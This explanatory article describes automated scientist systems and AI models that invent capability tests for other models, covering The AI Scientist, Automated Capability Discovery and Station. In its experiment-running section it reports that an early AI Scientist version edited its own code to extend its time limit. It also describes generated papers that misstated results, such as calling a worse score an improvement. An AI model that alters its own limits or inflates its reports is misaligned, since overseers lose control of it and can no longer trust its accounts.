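# AI systems that set their own research questions and invent tests for other models

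## What does it mean for a model to set its own research question?

An automated scientist is a computer system that proposes a research question, runs experiments to answer it and writes up the result. Since 2024, several groups have built such systems on foundation models, which are large models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini that developers train on broad data and people use for many kinds of task. Other groups have used one foundation model to invent tasks for another, to find out what the second model can and cannot do. Both kinds of system decide what to ask, which used to be a person's job.

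Most AI systems that set their own research questions run as agents, which are models that act in steps and use tools, for example to search the web or to write and run code. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes the usual cycle, in which the model plans, writes code, reads the output, and starts again with it added to its input.

The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners, automates machine-learning research. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how it gathers ideas for studies, discards those too similar to published work, codes and runs the experiments, and fills in a conference-paper template section by section. In one trial, the team gave it little more than a workshop's theme, the limitations of deep learning.

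*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) introduces Automated Capability Discovery, a system in which a scientist model writes capability probes, or tasks that test whether a model can do something, and a subject model attempts them. The same model can play both roles, as GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, did in the main experiment. One probe gave the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog and asked the model to reverse the words, then capitalise each one, then replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o made the first two changes but not the third. Lu and colleagues present this as a puzzling failure to follow simple instructions. It may be one, but capitalising had already turned "dog" into "Dog", so a strictly literal reader would find no "dog" to replace.

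When a task has a single correct answer, a short program marks the answers. For open-ended tasks, Lu and colleagues use an AI judge, a model that scores answers, ideas or papers.

### Who decides what

A system can be called "autonomous" without setting its own research question. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), counts a system as an autonomous research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. A program that only searches the literature can meet that definition.

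*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions: choosing a research area, meaning the field or theme to look in; framing and choosing a particular question within it; and choosing which results to show. In the best-known demonstrations, people chose the area. The AI Scientist works inside a subfield of machine learning that the user names, Jr. AI Scientist starts from a baseline paper that someone gives it, and Google's AI co-scientist generates hypotheses for goals that scientists state.

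These starting points leave very different amounts of room for choosing a question. A subfield contains thousands of possible questions, while a baseline paper nearly fixes the question, since most of what remains is how to improve on that paper. The difference between choosing an area and choosing a question is therefore a matter of degree, and judging how much a system chose for itself requires reading its instructions, not just its name or its designers' description. Fujimura's own system works from an instruction document of about 7,300 words, but only one or two sentences set the area, by pointing the agent towards societal problems and open data. One question the system produced was how to re-sample locations in Switzerland to estimate change in crop diversity.

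Choosing which outputs to show is easier to overlook, because it happens after the system has produced them. Yamada and colleagues picked the most promising outputs at each stage before submitting three manuscripts to a workshop. They point out that without any filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others and at a greater total cost. That is a fair reply if the question is whether the system can produce such a paper at all, but readers also need to know how often it does so to judge the value of a typical run.

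The same division applies to capability probing. Lu and colleagues barely restricted the area. They started the collection with trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and instructed the scientist model to come up with interesting new ones. Over 5,000 rounds, 1,330 tasks passed an automatic filter, and the researchers picked the handful they discuss in detail.

### The archive loop

Underneath, the two kinds of system share a procedure from a branch of computer science called open-ended search, which studies programs that keep producing new things without a fixed end point. In outline it goes like this:

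1. The system keeps an archive, a stored collection of earlier ideas or tasks. Designers often seed it with a few simple entries.
2. It feeds part of the archive to a foundation model and asks for something unlike what is there.
3. A novelty check decides whether the proposal is new enough to keep.
4. The system tries the proposal out, by running the experiment or by giving the task to the subject model.
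5. It stores the result in the archive and goes back to step 2.

Lu and colleagues write the proposal step as drawing an item *a*ₜ from a model *M* conditioned on *C*ₜ₋₁, a subset of the archive. They use a subset because the archive soon grows too large to feed in whole. Systems differ in details such as the order of the later steps and when an idea enters the archive. The AI Scientist, for instance, builds its archive of research directions before it runs any experiments.

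The novelty check often relies on embedding distance. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model uses to represent a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. The distance between two lists therefore measures how different the texts are. Automated Capability Discovery uses this distance to find the archived tasks nearest to a new proposal, then asks the scientist model whether the proposal is "interestingly new" compared with them. The AI Scientist searches the published literature instead. The two checks can give different results, because an idea may be new to the archive but already published.

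Measuring novelty as distance goes back to an algorithm called novelty search, by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley. As *Agent Spaces* (2021) sets out, the algorithm scores a behaviour *b* by its average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours *b*₁, …, *b*ₖ in the archive:

N(*b*) = (1/*k*) · [d(*b*, *b*₁) + … + d(*b*, *b*ₖ)]

A high score means that the archive is sparse around *b*. Lehman and Stanley deliberately left task success out of the formula. Their standard illustration, which *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) also uses, is a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends. If the search rewards robots for getting closer to the exit, it favours those that run into a dead end near the exit and discards those that first head in an unpromising direction, even though that is the way out. Rewarding only behaviour that differs from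 earlier behaviour avoids this problem. Research also has routes to a result that look unpromising at first, so this is a reasonable argument against giving an automated scientist a single number to maximise.

### Why "interesting" is hard to score

Difference alone, however, is easy to achieve. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. Every arrangement is new, and the agent can learn each one, but nobody would call the activity worthwhile. They invoke Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and argue that a program that maximises a novelty formula will find superficial variations that satisfy it.

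Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who learns from the sequence of items a system produces. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after studying the first *t* items. The sequence is novel if a less predictable item always comes later, that is, if for every *t* and every *T* > *t* there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. It is learnable if studying more items always lowers the expected error on a later item, so that E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*. A system is open-ended for that observer when its sequence is both novel and learnable.

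A television showing random static fails the test because the observer soon learns that it is all uniform noise, and after that no item is less predictable than the last. Switching to arbitrary new channels keeps surprising the observer, but the sequence is not learnable because the old channels carry no information about the next one.

Unlike the plain distance score, this rules out noise. But it makes what counts as interesting depend on the observer's error function. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the interesting features are the ones the observer has decided are useful to learn about. A mouse would find a series of aircraft designs new but learn nothing from them, and a sufficiently advanced alien would not find them new. For a research system, the observer is presumably a scientist in the field, and no one has written down that scientist's error function.

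*OMNI* proposes using a foundation model, rather than a formula, to judge which tasks are interesting. People write about what interests or bores them, so a model trained on their writing should have picked up something of the distinction. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 useful tasks, 90 "boring" ones such as collecting more pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard ones. When the language model judged a task boring, the program cut its chance of selection to a thousandth. Agents trained on the resulting mix did better than agents trained on tasks drawn uniformly, or on tasks chosen only because the agents were making progress at them. However, the experimenters had decided beforehand which tasks were boring, and had made them boring in one obvious way. The result supports using a model to weed out repetitive tasks, but whether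 a model can recognise a good research question is much harder to establish.

Newer evidence comes from mathematics. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested what predicts which theorems contributors to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, mark as main results. The task was to pick the marked theorem from a pair of one marked and one unmarked theorem in the same subfield, where random guessing is right half the time. Choosing by the ratio of proof length to statement length, a popular stand-in for interest, was right 68.5% of the time. A weighted combination of many features of the statement and proof was right 78% of the time, an AI judge that read only the statement 76%, and the two together 81%. So no single measured property captures what mathematicians choose as main results, and the AI judge's opinion adds to the computed features but doesn't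 replace them.

Two of Gangloff's further results matter more for systems that choose questions. In one test, the judge had to pick a real theorem out of a group of close variants that a language model had written to be dull. With the trivial variants removed, it ranked the real theorem first in only 45% of groups, against 26% for a random pick. The archive loop has to tell good ideas from their close variants in every round. In the other test, the judge had to identify a file's main definitions instead of its theorems, and it scored barely above chance, at 55%. The best predictor of a main definition was how much later work had used it. Research questions may be more like definitions in this respect, valued for what they lead to. Most of the features that worked well for theorems came from the finished proof, which an agent choosing its next question does not yet have.

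### Earlier systems

Programs that choose what to investigate are much older than foundation models. Lenat (1977), in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, described AM, which started with about a hundred elementary concepts from set theory and explored from there using some 250 hand-written rules of thumb. The rules added small tasks to a queue, each with reasons for doing it. One task might be to look for generalisations of prime numbers because primes had proved so useful. Within an hour AM had rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including arithmetic. AM relied on its rules to judge what was interesting, as today's systems rely on a foundation model. Later, robot scientists added physical experiments. Adam, designed in 2004, looked for the unknown genes behind certain yeast enzymes, and its builders reported its discoveries in 2009. It took the matching genes from other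 organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and tested each match as a hypothesis by growing yeast. Its builders had fixed the form of every question, and the robot filled in the gene and the enzyme. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, report 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, of which Adam's experiments confirmed 12. Adam also drew a wrong conclusion about one gene, because its model of yeast left out a form of regulation that could equally explain the growth data. Its successor Eve, according to the review *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, identified an anticancer compound with potential activity against malaria.

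The idea's other source is robotics and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) use "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate and pursue their own goals. They define a goal as a pair (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact code for the goal and *R* is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot in a maze, *z* might be a pair of coordinates and *R* the closeness to that spot. They start from a psychological definition of a goal as something an organism is committed to approaching, but their formal version requires only the code and the function.

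"Self-set goal" has an equally modest sense when the goal is a research question or a test. It means that the system formulates and selects a question or task within whatever area people have given it, and does not imply that the system wants anything. Nachkov and colleagues, who built a small agent that proposes its own tasks in words, write that the goals always depend on the program and its standing instructions, even where "it appears they are choosing their own goals". Left to itself over many runs, their agent chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in the text such models are trained on. It explored the files around it only when its instructions told it to.

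## How does an automated scientist get from an idea to a written paper?

Outsiders can follow The AI Scientist more closely than most automated scientists because its builders have published its prompts, its settings and long stretches of its output. The first version came out in August 2024 and the second in April 2025, and *Nature* published a paper covering both in March 2026. The versions differ mainly in where the experiment code comes from. The 2024 version is template-based, which means it starts from a small working program that a person wrote and does its research by changing it. The later version is template-free, so it writes its own code and needs only a theme to start from. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe the template-based version in *The AI Scientist*, and Yamada and colleagues, a team with mostly the same members, describe the two together.

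### Proposing ideas from a template

A template holds code for a small training run, a script that plots the results, and an empty conference paper with section headings. The team built three templates. One trains diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, and another trains small language models. The third studies "grokking", a poorly understood effect in which a network starts to get unseen examples right long after it has learned its training examples. Each run began with one or two seed ideas from people, such as changing the batch size (the number of examples the network processes at each update), and the system then had to add 50 more.

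To get a new idea, the system prompts the model to act as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish. It gives the model a description of the task, the template's code and the ideas generated so far, and requests "the next impactful and creative idea" that the code makes feasible. The model may not use extra datasets, and its ideas should matter beyond the particular dataset or model being studied. The model first writes out its reasoning, including how the idea differs from the earlier ones. Then it fills in a record with six fields: a short name, a title, an outline of the experiment, and its own scores from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. It has up to three rounds to revise the record.

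The model then searches the literature to check whether the idea is new. Instructed to be "a harsh critic for novelty", it queries Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and reads the abstracts of the top ten results. It can refine its query for up to ten rounds. If it finds a paper that overlaps significantly with the idea, it marks the idea as not novel and the system drops it. The idea passes if the search finds no such paper, and the model that proposed the idea also decides when it has searched enough.

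In the full design, the archive also includes the review scores of finished papers, so the model has access to how well its earlier ideas worked. Lu and colleagues left the scores out of the runs they report so that they could work on many papers in parallel, and they saw no fall in the average review score. In those runs, however, the model wrote its fiftieth idea with access to the earlier proposals but not their results.

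### How the list changes as it grows

Yamada and colleagues print all 50 ideas from one grokking run, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, to propose ideas. The seed idea was to vary the batch size. The next ideas mostly change one part of the training set-up, such as the network's size, its starting weights or the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Later ideas more often borrow a quantity from machine-learning theory, such as mutual information, and track it as grokking happens. The plans also get longer. Idea 1 takes a few sentences, while most plans from idea 10 onwards are numbered lists, some with ten steps.

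Some later ideas also repeat earlier ones. Idea 46 has the same short name as idea 15 because both track mutual information, though the later plan estimates it differently. Ideas 20 and 47 are both about "lottery tickets", small parts of a network that can learn a task on their own, and the literature search rejected both. The model could see the earlier versions in its archive, but this did not reliably stop it from proposing them again.

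The scores don't help in choosing between ideas. The model gave 48 of its 50 ideas a 9 for interestingness and the other two an 8, despite an instruction to be "cautious and realistic". Whether an idea became a paper depended on the literature search and on whether the code worked. In a run on the diffusion template with the same model, 49 of 51 ideas passed the search, 38 got through their experiments, and all 38 became papers.

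### One idea, from record to finished paper

One of those 38 papers shows the later steps. The template trains small diffusion models to produce points on a plane that form a circle, a line, a pair of crescents or a dinosaur. In the sixth round, the model proposed splitting the noise-removing network into two branches, one for the overall shape and one for fine detail, with a learned balance between them that shifts as the noise comes off. The network's estimate of the noise in a point *x* at step *t* becomes

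ε(*x*, *t*) = *w*₁(*t*) · ε_global(*x*, *t*) + *w*₂(*t*) · ε_local(*x*′, *t*)

where *x*′ is an expanded version of the point, with four numbers in place of two, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. The model scored the idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty, and its literature search found nothing too close.

The system runs its experiments with Aider, an open-source coding assistant that uses a language model to edit code. Aider is given the baseline results, plans up to five runs, and changes the code for one run at a time. If a run crashes or exceeds its two-hour limit, Aider gets the error message and can try again, up to four times. After a successful run, it reads the results, writes notes in the style of a lab journal, and revises its plan for the next run. In some runs, the first version of the system edited its own code to extend the time limit.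 Its builders advise running such systems in a strict sandbox, with isolated containers, restricted internet access and limits on storage.

The figures below, from the finished paper, are estimates of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generated points are from the true distribution, so lower is better.

| Run | Circle | Dinosaur | Line | Crescents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, one branch | 0.354 | 0.989 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
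| Two branches, fixed equal weights | 0.369 | 0.820 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
| Two branches, learned weights | 0.347 | 0.871 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| Study of how the weights evolve | 0.361 | 1.034 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
| Larger network for the weights | 0.345 | 0.862 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

The system's headline result was a 12.8% fall in the dinosaur score, from 0.989 to 0.862, where lower is better. The table supports the idea less than that suggests. Fixed equal weights scored better on the dinosaur than any learned weights, even though the idea was to learn the weights. Judging by its description, the fourth run studied the learned weights without changing the method, yet its dinosaur score was 0.163 worse than the third run's. This gap is larger than the headline improvement, so much of that improvement could be chance. Repeating each run a few times would have settled whether it was.

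Aider then writes the paper section by section from the notes and plots, starting with the introduction and continuing through background, methods, experimental set-up, results and conclusion. It can see the sections it has already written, and is told to use only real results and real citations. The related-work section comes last. Over as many as 20 rounds, the system searches Semantic Scholar for papers to compare with the nearly complete draft, and notes where and how to cite each one it picks. The program adds the bibliography entries itself, so the model cannot garble them. The dual-scale paper ended up with nine references. A final pass cuts repetition, and the system gets up to five rounds to fix errors that stop the document from compiling.

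Lu and colleagues checked the paper's main numbers against the experiment logs and found that they matched exactly. The text around the numbers was less reliable. The system described a rise in divergence on the crescents, from 0.090 to 0.093, as a "3.3% improvement", and wrote in its conclusion that divergence had fallen on all four datasets. It also named the wrong graphics chips, because it had no way of knowing which ones it was running on. More seriously, the detail branch in the code used only two of the four numbers in *x*′, so it never received the enlarged input that the paper describes.

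Lu and colleagues suspect that when the method works, it does so for a different reason from the one given in the paper. The network resembles a "mixture of experts", in which several sub-networks share the work and a small extra network sets how much each one contributes. They compare the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently without fully understanding why it succeeds. The pipeline's own AI judge, the Automated Reviewer, recommended rejecting the paper. Two of its five criticisms mention an "aggregator", a component the paper does not have.

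The run that produced this paper cost about $250, mostly in model fees, or about $6.60 for each of its 38 papers. Lu and colleagues give a general figure of $10 to $15 a paper, since other templates and models turned fewer ideas into papers. Each run took about 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. These costs don't include the work of the people who built the templates.

### Writing the code from scratch

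The template-free version replaces the code in the idea prompt with a description of a theme, such as a workshop's call for papers. The model, by default OpenAI's o3, is prompted for proposals "resembling exciting grant proposals" that each grow out of a simple question or observation and are feasible for an academic lab. The literature search is now part of writing the idea. The model has to search at least once before it can finalise a proposal, and it revises the proposal based on what it finds. The record of each idea now includes a short hypothesis, a summary of related work, an abstract, a list of experiments and a list of risks, and the model no longer scores its own ideas.

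For the workshop trial, the system produced 25 ideas in core machine learning and 136 for practical applications. People kept three of the 161 ideas and picked one final paper for each, from a total of 30 experimental attempts and 37 drafts.

The system runs experiments as a tree search. Each node is one attempt, consisting of a plan, a program and the results of running it, including error messages, measurements and plots. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the program. If it crashes, the system marks the node as buggy. If it runs, a model that can read images checks the plots, and a misleading or unlabelled plot also makes the node buggy. The system then extends several nodes at once, repairing buggy ones and improving working ones. To choose among working nodes, it uses GPT-4o to compare their measurements, training progress and plot quality.

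The search passes through four stages:

| Stage | Work | When it ends | Nodes allowed in the workshop trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | Get a simple version working | The code runs without errors | 21 |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Adjust settings such as the learning rate | See below | 12 |
| Research agenda | Run the main experiments | The budget runs out | 12 |
| Ablation studies | Remove or vary parts to see what each contributes | The budget runs out | 12 |

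At the end of each stage, a model compares the nodes at the tips of the branches and picks the most promising one as the starting point for the next stage, and the system abandons the rest. Good measurements make a node more likely to be picked, so this choice tends to carry forward the attempt in which the method happened to look best. The system partly guards against this with replication nodes, which rerun an experiment with different random seeds to give an average and a spread. However, the prompt for finding faults in an experiment includes the line "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor because we'll take care of that later."

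Yamada and colleagues give two different rules for ending the tuning stage. In their main account, it ends when training has stabilized and the code has run on at least two datasets. In the supplement, it ends when the new code beats the baseline on measures that the model itself chose. Read strictly, the second rule would stop a method that never beats its baseline from reaching the main experiments. But one of the workshop papers reports such a method, so the first rule probably describes the system better.

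The supplement also follows one idea through all four stages. The idea was to stop image classifiers from relying on irrelevant cues, such as the colour of a handwritten digit, by penalising a network whenever its error depends on the cue. The main measure was accuracy on the combination of digit and colour that the network gets wrong most often.

In the first stage, three working attempts scored 70%, 95% and 96% on this measure. In the second stage, after tuning, the method scored 95.4% on coloured digits, compared with 94.4% for ordinary training, but on coloured pictures of clothing it scored 31.1%, compared with 31.5% for ordinary training. The third stage added new variants of the method and a harder dataset of small colour photographs. Every method, including ordinary training, now scored 100% on the digits and the clothing, so those two tests no longer showed any difference between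 the methods. On the photographs, ordinary training reached 80.9%, the best variant 81.5% and the "multi-scale" variant 71.1%. In the summary of the plots, the multi-scale variant is nevertheless credited with "improving robustness". One of the ten ablation studies in the fourth stage compared four ways of changing the strength of the penalty during training.

That wrong summary could affect the finished paper. In the template-free version, a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 drafts the whole paper in one go, rather than section by section as before, from a condensed record of the experiments prepared by another model. It then revises the draft in several rounds, using output from a formatting checker and comments from a model that looks at the figures. If the condensed record repeats a misreading of a plot, the drafting model may well repeat it too.

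A paper can also end up much narrower than its idea. One of the workshop submissions began as a proposal to make networks better at combining familiar parts in new ways. The original plan included tests on two standard benchmarks, machine translation, and turning sentences into formal queries, but the finished paper included only tests on made-up arithmetic expressions. Producing a paper usually takes between several hours and the team's 15-hour limit.

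### Other ways of generating ideas

In The AI Scientist, a single pipeline controls everything, and its archive consists of its own proposals. Du and Chung (2026) compare it with systems that are organized differently in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* Kosmos combines literature search and data analysis through a shared store of knowledge. In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, one root agent assigns research tasks to sub-agents. Du and Chung's own system, Station, has no agent that assigns the work.

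People give Station a broad question, such as whether a program trained by trial and error forms internal plans, along with the models and software needed to study it. Six agents then choose their own research questions. In the reported runs, three used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two used Claude Opus 4.8 and one used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each run lasts 300 "ticks", and at each tick every agent receives new information and responds. The agents can run experiments, talk to each other, and publish papers inside the system for the others to read and build on.

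Left alone, such agents may drift towards questions that are easy to answer and then justify them as important. Du and Chung link this to the streetlight effect, the habit of studying what is easy to study rather than what matters most. To counter it, they added a Supervisor agent that cannot run experiments or publish. It requires each of the other agents to submit a proposal that sets out its research direction and scientific value, and to commit to that direction for a fixed number of ticks. The Supervisor lets an agent change course early only in exceptional cases, such as when an essential piece of software is unavailable.

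The other mechanism, Meta Reflection, makes each agent stop every 50 ticks and answer a question about its own work, often from the point of view of a human researcher in the field. GPT-5.5 writes all of these answers, whichever model runs the agent, to make the assessment more independent. With both mechanisms in place, agents changed direction less often. At the end, a separate agent combines the agents' findings into a report of about 8,000 words.

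The archives also differ in content. When The AI Scientist's model proposed an idea in the 2024 runs, it saw a list of untested proposals, all from the same model. A Station agent can read papers that report results, some by agents running on other companies' models, and can base its next question on another agent's findings.

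## How does one model invent tests for another?

Like Station, Automated Capability Discovery (Lu et al., February 2025) lets its scientist model build on earlier results, because its archive records whether the subject model could do each task. A round takes a few model calls and costs about ten cents, so the team could afford 5,000 rounds for each pair of models it studied.

### What the scientist model writes

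The archive consists of task families, which are short Python programs that each set two related tasks and mark the answers. Lu and colleagues simplified the format from a standard by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The scientist fills in a record with the family's name, a description, the capability it measures and an estimate, from 1 to 5, of how hard a person would find it. Of the program's three functions, one holds the data for the two tasks, another turns the data into instructions for the subject, and a third scores each answer 1 for success or 0 for failure. An answer that makes the scoring function crash gets 0. Because the scientist writes working code, the team runs all of it inside containers without network access.

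The greeting family at the start of the archive, "hello_world", has two messages, "Hello, world!" and "Greetings, universe!". Its scoring function checks whether the subject's answer matches the message exactly.

For open-ended tasks, the scoring function can send the instructions, the answer and a list of criteria to the AI judge, GPT-4o. In the team's example, the subject writes a story from a one-line prompt. The judge checks whether the story has a clear beginning, middle and end and whether it reaches 200 words, although code could count the words. The scientist chooses between code and the judge for each task family, and is instructed to use the judge unless code would do better.

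### Proposing and revising a family

At the start of a round, the scientist receives one earlier family in full, including its code, and summaries of several others. Lu and colleagues describe the sample as random, but their settings include ten "nearest neighbors for context". The program probably draws one family at random and adds the ones closest to it.

The scientist is instructed to create tasks that could reveal "surprising capabilities or failures" and to avoid combining too many concepts in one task. It first writes out its reasoning, which may include whether it expects the subject to succeed, and then writes the record and the code.

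The program tries the draft on the subject model and shows the scientist the outcome. The scientist can revise the draft up to five times, using a checklist that covers syntax errors, unclear instructions, missing data, answers given away in the instructions, and ways to score without doing the task. The program saves a family only if the scientist marks it as done.

The scientist also adjusts the difficulty at this point, after seeing how easily the subject solved the draft. The revision prompt sets no target difficulty. It requests a better implementation and allows for failure as long as the task is valid, so the scientist decides how hard to make the task. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, a later system that sets the difficulty by rule. AC/DC creates new models by merging existing ones and uses invented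 tasks to choose among them. Its program counts how many of the current models pass a task, then uses the count to decide whether to prompt the scientist for a harder version, an easier one or a new variant. AC/DC discards tasks that no model can solve, while Automated Capability Discovery keeps them because it looks for failures as well as successes.

### Deciding what to keep

To check novelty, the program writes a short text with the family's name, description, capability, estimated difficulty, an example instruction and whether the subject succeeded. It embeds this text and finds the five closest families in the archive. GPT-4o then compares the new family with those five and decides whether it is "interestingly new", taking into account the topic, the difficulty, the capability and the subject's result. GPT-4o makes this decision in every run, even when another model is the scientist.

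Lu and colleagues describe testing as the step after the novelty check, but the subject must attempt the tasks before the check, because the text that GPT-4o compares includes the subject's result. So a near copy of an old task may have a better chance of entering the archive if the subject fails it this time.

The subject reasons in writing before it answers, and the program marks only what follows the word "Answer". The settings are five attempts and a pass mark of 60%. The published success rates fit five attempts at each of a family's two tasks, or ten in all. For instance, 20 families in one cluster have a combined rate of 91.5%, which is 183 out of 200 attempts. Families above the mark count as discovered capabilities and families below it as failure modes. Lu and colleagues describe these as tasks that the subject "consistently" solves or fails. That overstates the consistency, because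 a family solved half of the time counts as a failure mode and one solved seven times in ten counts as a capability.

### One task, from proposal to label

The quick brown fox probe shows how much depends on the scoring function. GPT-4o's full answer was "Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The", which does not contain the word "cat".

The paper does not print the scoring code for this family. A function in the style of the greeting example might compute the right answer and compare it with the subject's:

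```python
def score(t, submission):
    words = t["text"].split()[::-1]
    words = [w.capitalize() for w in words]
    expected = " ".join(words).replace("dog", "cat")
    answer = submission.replace("Transformed Text:", "").strip()
    return 1.0 if answer == expected else 0.0
```

On the fox sentence, it would go through these steps:

| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Reverse the words | dog. lazy the over jumps fox brown quick The |
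| Capitalise each word | Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The |
| Replace "dog" with "cat" | Dog. Lazy The Over Jumps Fox Brown Quick The |

Python's replace function distinguishes capital from small letters, so the expected answer is exactly what GPT-4o wrote, and the function returns 1.

The team nevertheless lists this probe among GPT-4o's failures, so the real function probably worked differently. It may have compared the answer with a stored text beginning with "Cat", ignored capitals, or called the AI judge. Any of these would be reasonable, since most people who ask for "dog" to become "cat" would want "Dog" changed too. But GPT-4o's result then depends on a few lines of code it never sees, because the instructions don't specify whether to change "Dog". The scientist's checklist includes ambiguity, but this task family still passed the check.

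My version of the function also has to remove the words "Transformed Text:", because the instructions require the subject to put them before its answer. If the scientist forgot this step, no subject could pass the test.

Once the family has a score, GPT-4o compares it with its five neighbours and, in this case, accepts it. The family can then appear in the sample for a later round, and the scientist can build on it.

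Another failure from the same run is clearer. GPT-4o had to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12.

### What 5,000 rounds produced

Lu and colleagues ran three pairs of models for 5,000 rounds each. The last column of this table adds up their per-cluster pass rates.

| Scientist | Subject | Families kept | Clusters | Families the subject passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
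| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 27 | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 | 90% |

Llama3-8B is a small open model from Meta. The program forms the clusters by placing the families on a two-dimensional map according to their embeddings and grouping points that lie close together. GPT-4o then names each group.

When GPT-4o tested itself, its tasks ranged from puzzles, music and storytelling to recipes, legal drafting and code. It failed 143 of the 1,330 families. Puzzles, spatial manipulation and advanced mathematics made up 14% of the families but about 40% of the failures. GPT-4o passed 17 of the 31 mathematics families. It passed all 61 families on dialogue and social situations, all 41 on legal text and all 32 on recipes. Tasks like these rarely have one correct answer, so the perfect scores probably reflect how the AI judge graded as well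 as GPT-4o's ability.

The run cost $450, so the ten cents that Lu and colleagues report is the cost per round. About a quarter of the rounds added a family to the archive, which makes the cost about 34 cents per family kept.

By the end of the run, around 20% of new proposals were still passing the novelty check. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the system had not yet uncovered all of GPT-4o's capabilities. That may be so, but a scientist could also keep passing the check for a long time with modest variations. The check compares each proposal with only five neighbours, and a difference in difficulty or outcome can count towards being new.

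When GPT-4o wrote tasks for Llama3-8B, it chose much the same topics as it had for itself. Llama3-8B passed 28% of these puzzle families, whereas GPT-4o had passed 70% of its own. Llama3-8B could not rotate a three-by-three grid of ones and zeros by a quarter turn, and in one logic puzzle it repeated the same deduction until it ran out of space. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023, before the tested version of Llama was released, so GPT-4o cannot have read about that model's weaknesses.

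These pass rates come from different tasks, so they don't measure the gap between the two models. To measure that gap, Lu and colleagues gave Llama3-8B all 1,330 task families from GPT-4o's run, with the same instructions and scoring. Llama3-8B did much worse than GPT-4o on tasks that take several steps, and came closer on imaginative writing. This comparison is better, but it is somewhat biased against Llama3-8B because the scientist had adjusted those tasks to GPT-4o.

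### What changed when Claude was the scientist

Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than doubled the number of families, and they were more abstract. Its clusters have names such as "Quantum Biology and Computational System Design" and "Synesthesia-inspired AI and cross-modal system design". On the map, its tasks cover most of the area that GPT-4o's cover and extend beyond it. Lu and colleagues suggest that this reflects the "creative personality" that Anthropic trained into the model, and recommend using several scientist models together to produce a wider range of tests.

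One of Claude's families asks for a mathematical model of a fictional ecosystem in caves lit by glowing crystals. The subject has to choose the main species, write differential equations for them, and find the points at which the system is in balance. GPT-4o did all this in the required format, and the team presents the answer as a success. Its equation for the crystals, however, says that their quantity grows at a rate *r*₁ and decays at a rate *d*₁:

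d*x*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*x*₁ − *d*₁*x*₁

The right-hand side is zero only if there are no crystals or if the two rates are equal. GPT-4o listed four balance points with crystals present but did not mention that the rates must be equal. The task required a "mathematically sound" model, and a reader who worked through the answer would have found a mistake in its first equation. Lu and colleagues point out that tasks as unusual as Claude's are extremely difficult to score automatically.

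### Do the counts measure the same thing?

GPT-4o judges the novelty of every scientist's proposals, so lenient judging by Claude can't explain the gap between 2,873 and 1,330. GPT-4o also judges the open-ended answers in every run.

The counts still depend on the scientist's style. GPT-4o checks whether each proposal differs from the nearest families, and a task that combines quantum physics, linguistics and music will differ on the surface from one that combines quantum physics, biology and climate. Nine of Claude's 46 clusters have "quantum" in their names and together hold 633 families, 22% of the total. The count measures how often GPT-4o accepted a proposal as different from its neighbours, not the number of separate abilities tested.

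The Claude run's 46 clusters mostly reflect its larger number of families. The grouping method needs at least 16 families to form a cluster, so a larger collection tends to have more clusters. The average cluster has 53 families in the GPT-4o run and 62 in the Claude run.

The number of failures is a more useful measure for finding a model's weaknesses. GPT-4o failed about 290 of the task families Claude invented, roughly twice the 143 it failed of its own, and the Claude run cost only about 50% more. Claude was the more productive scientist by that measure, though its tasks are harder to score.

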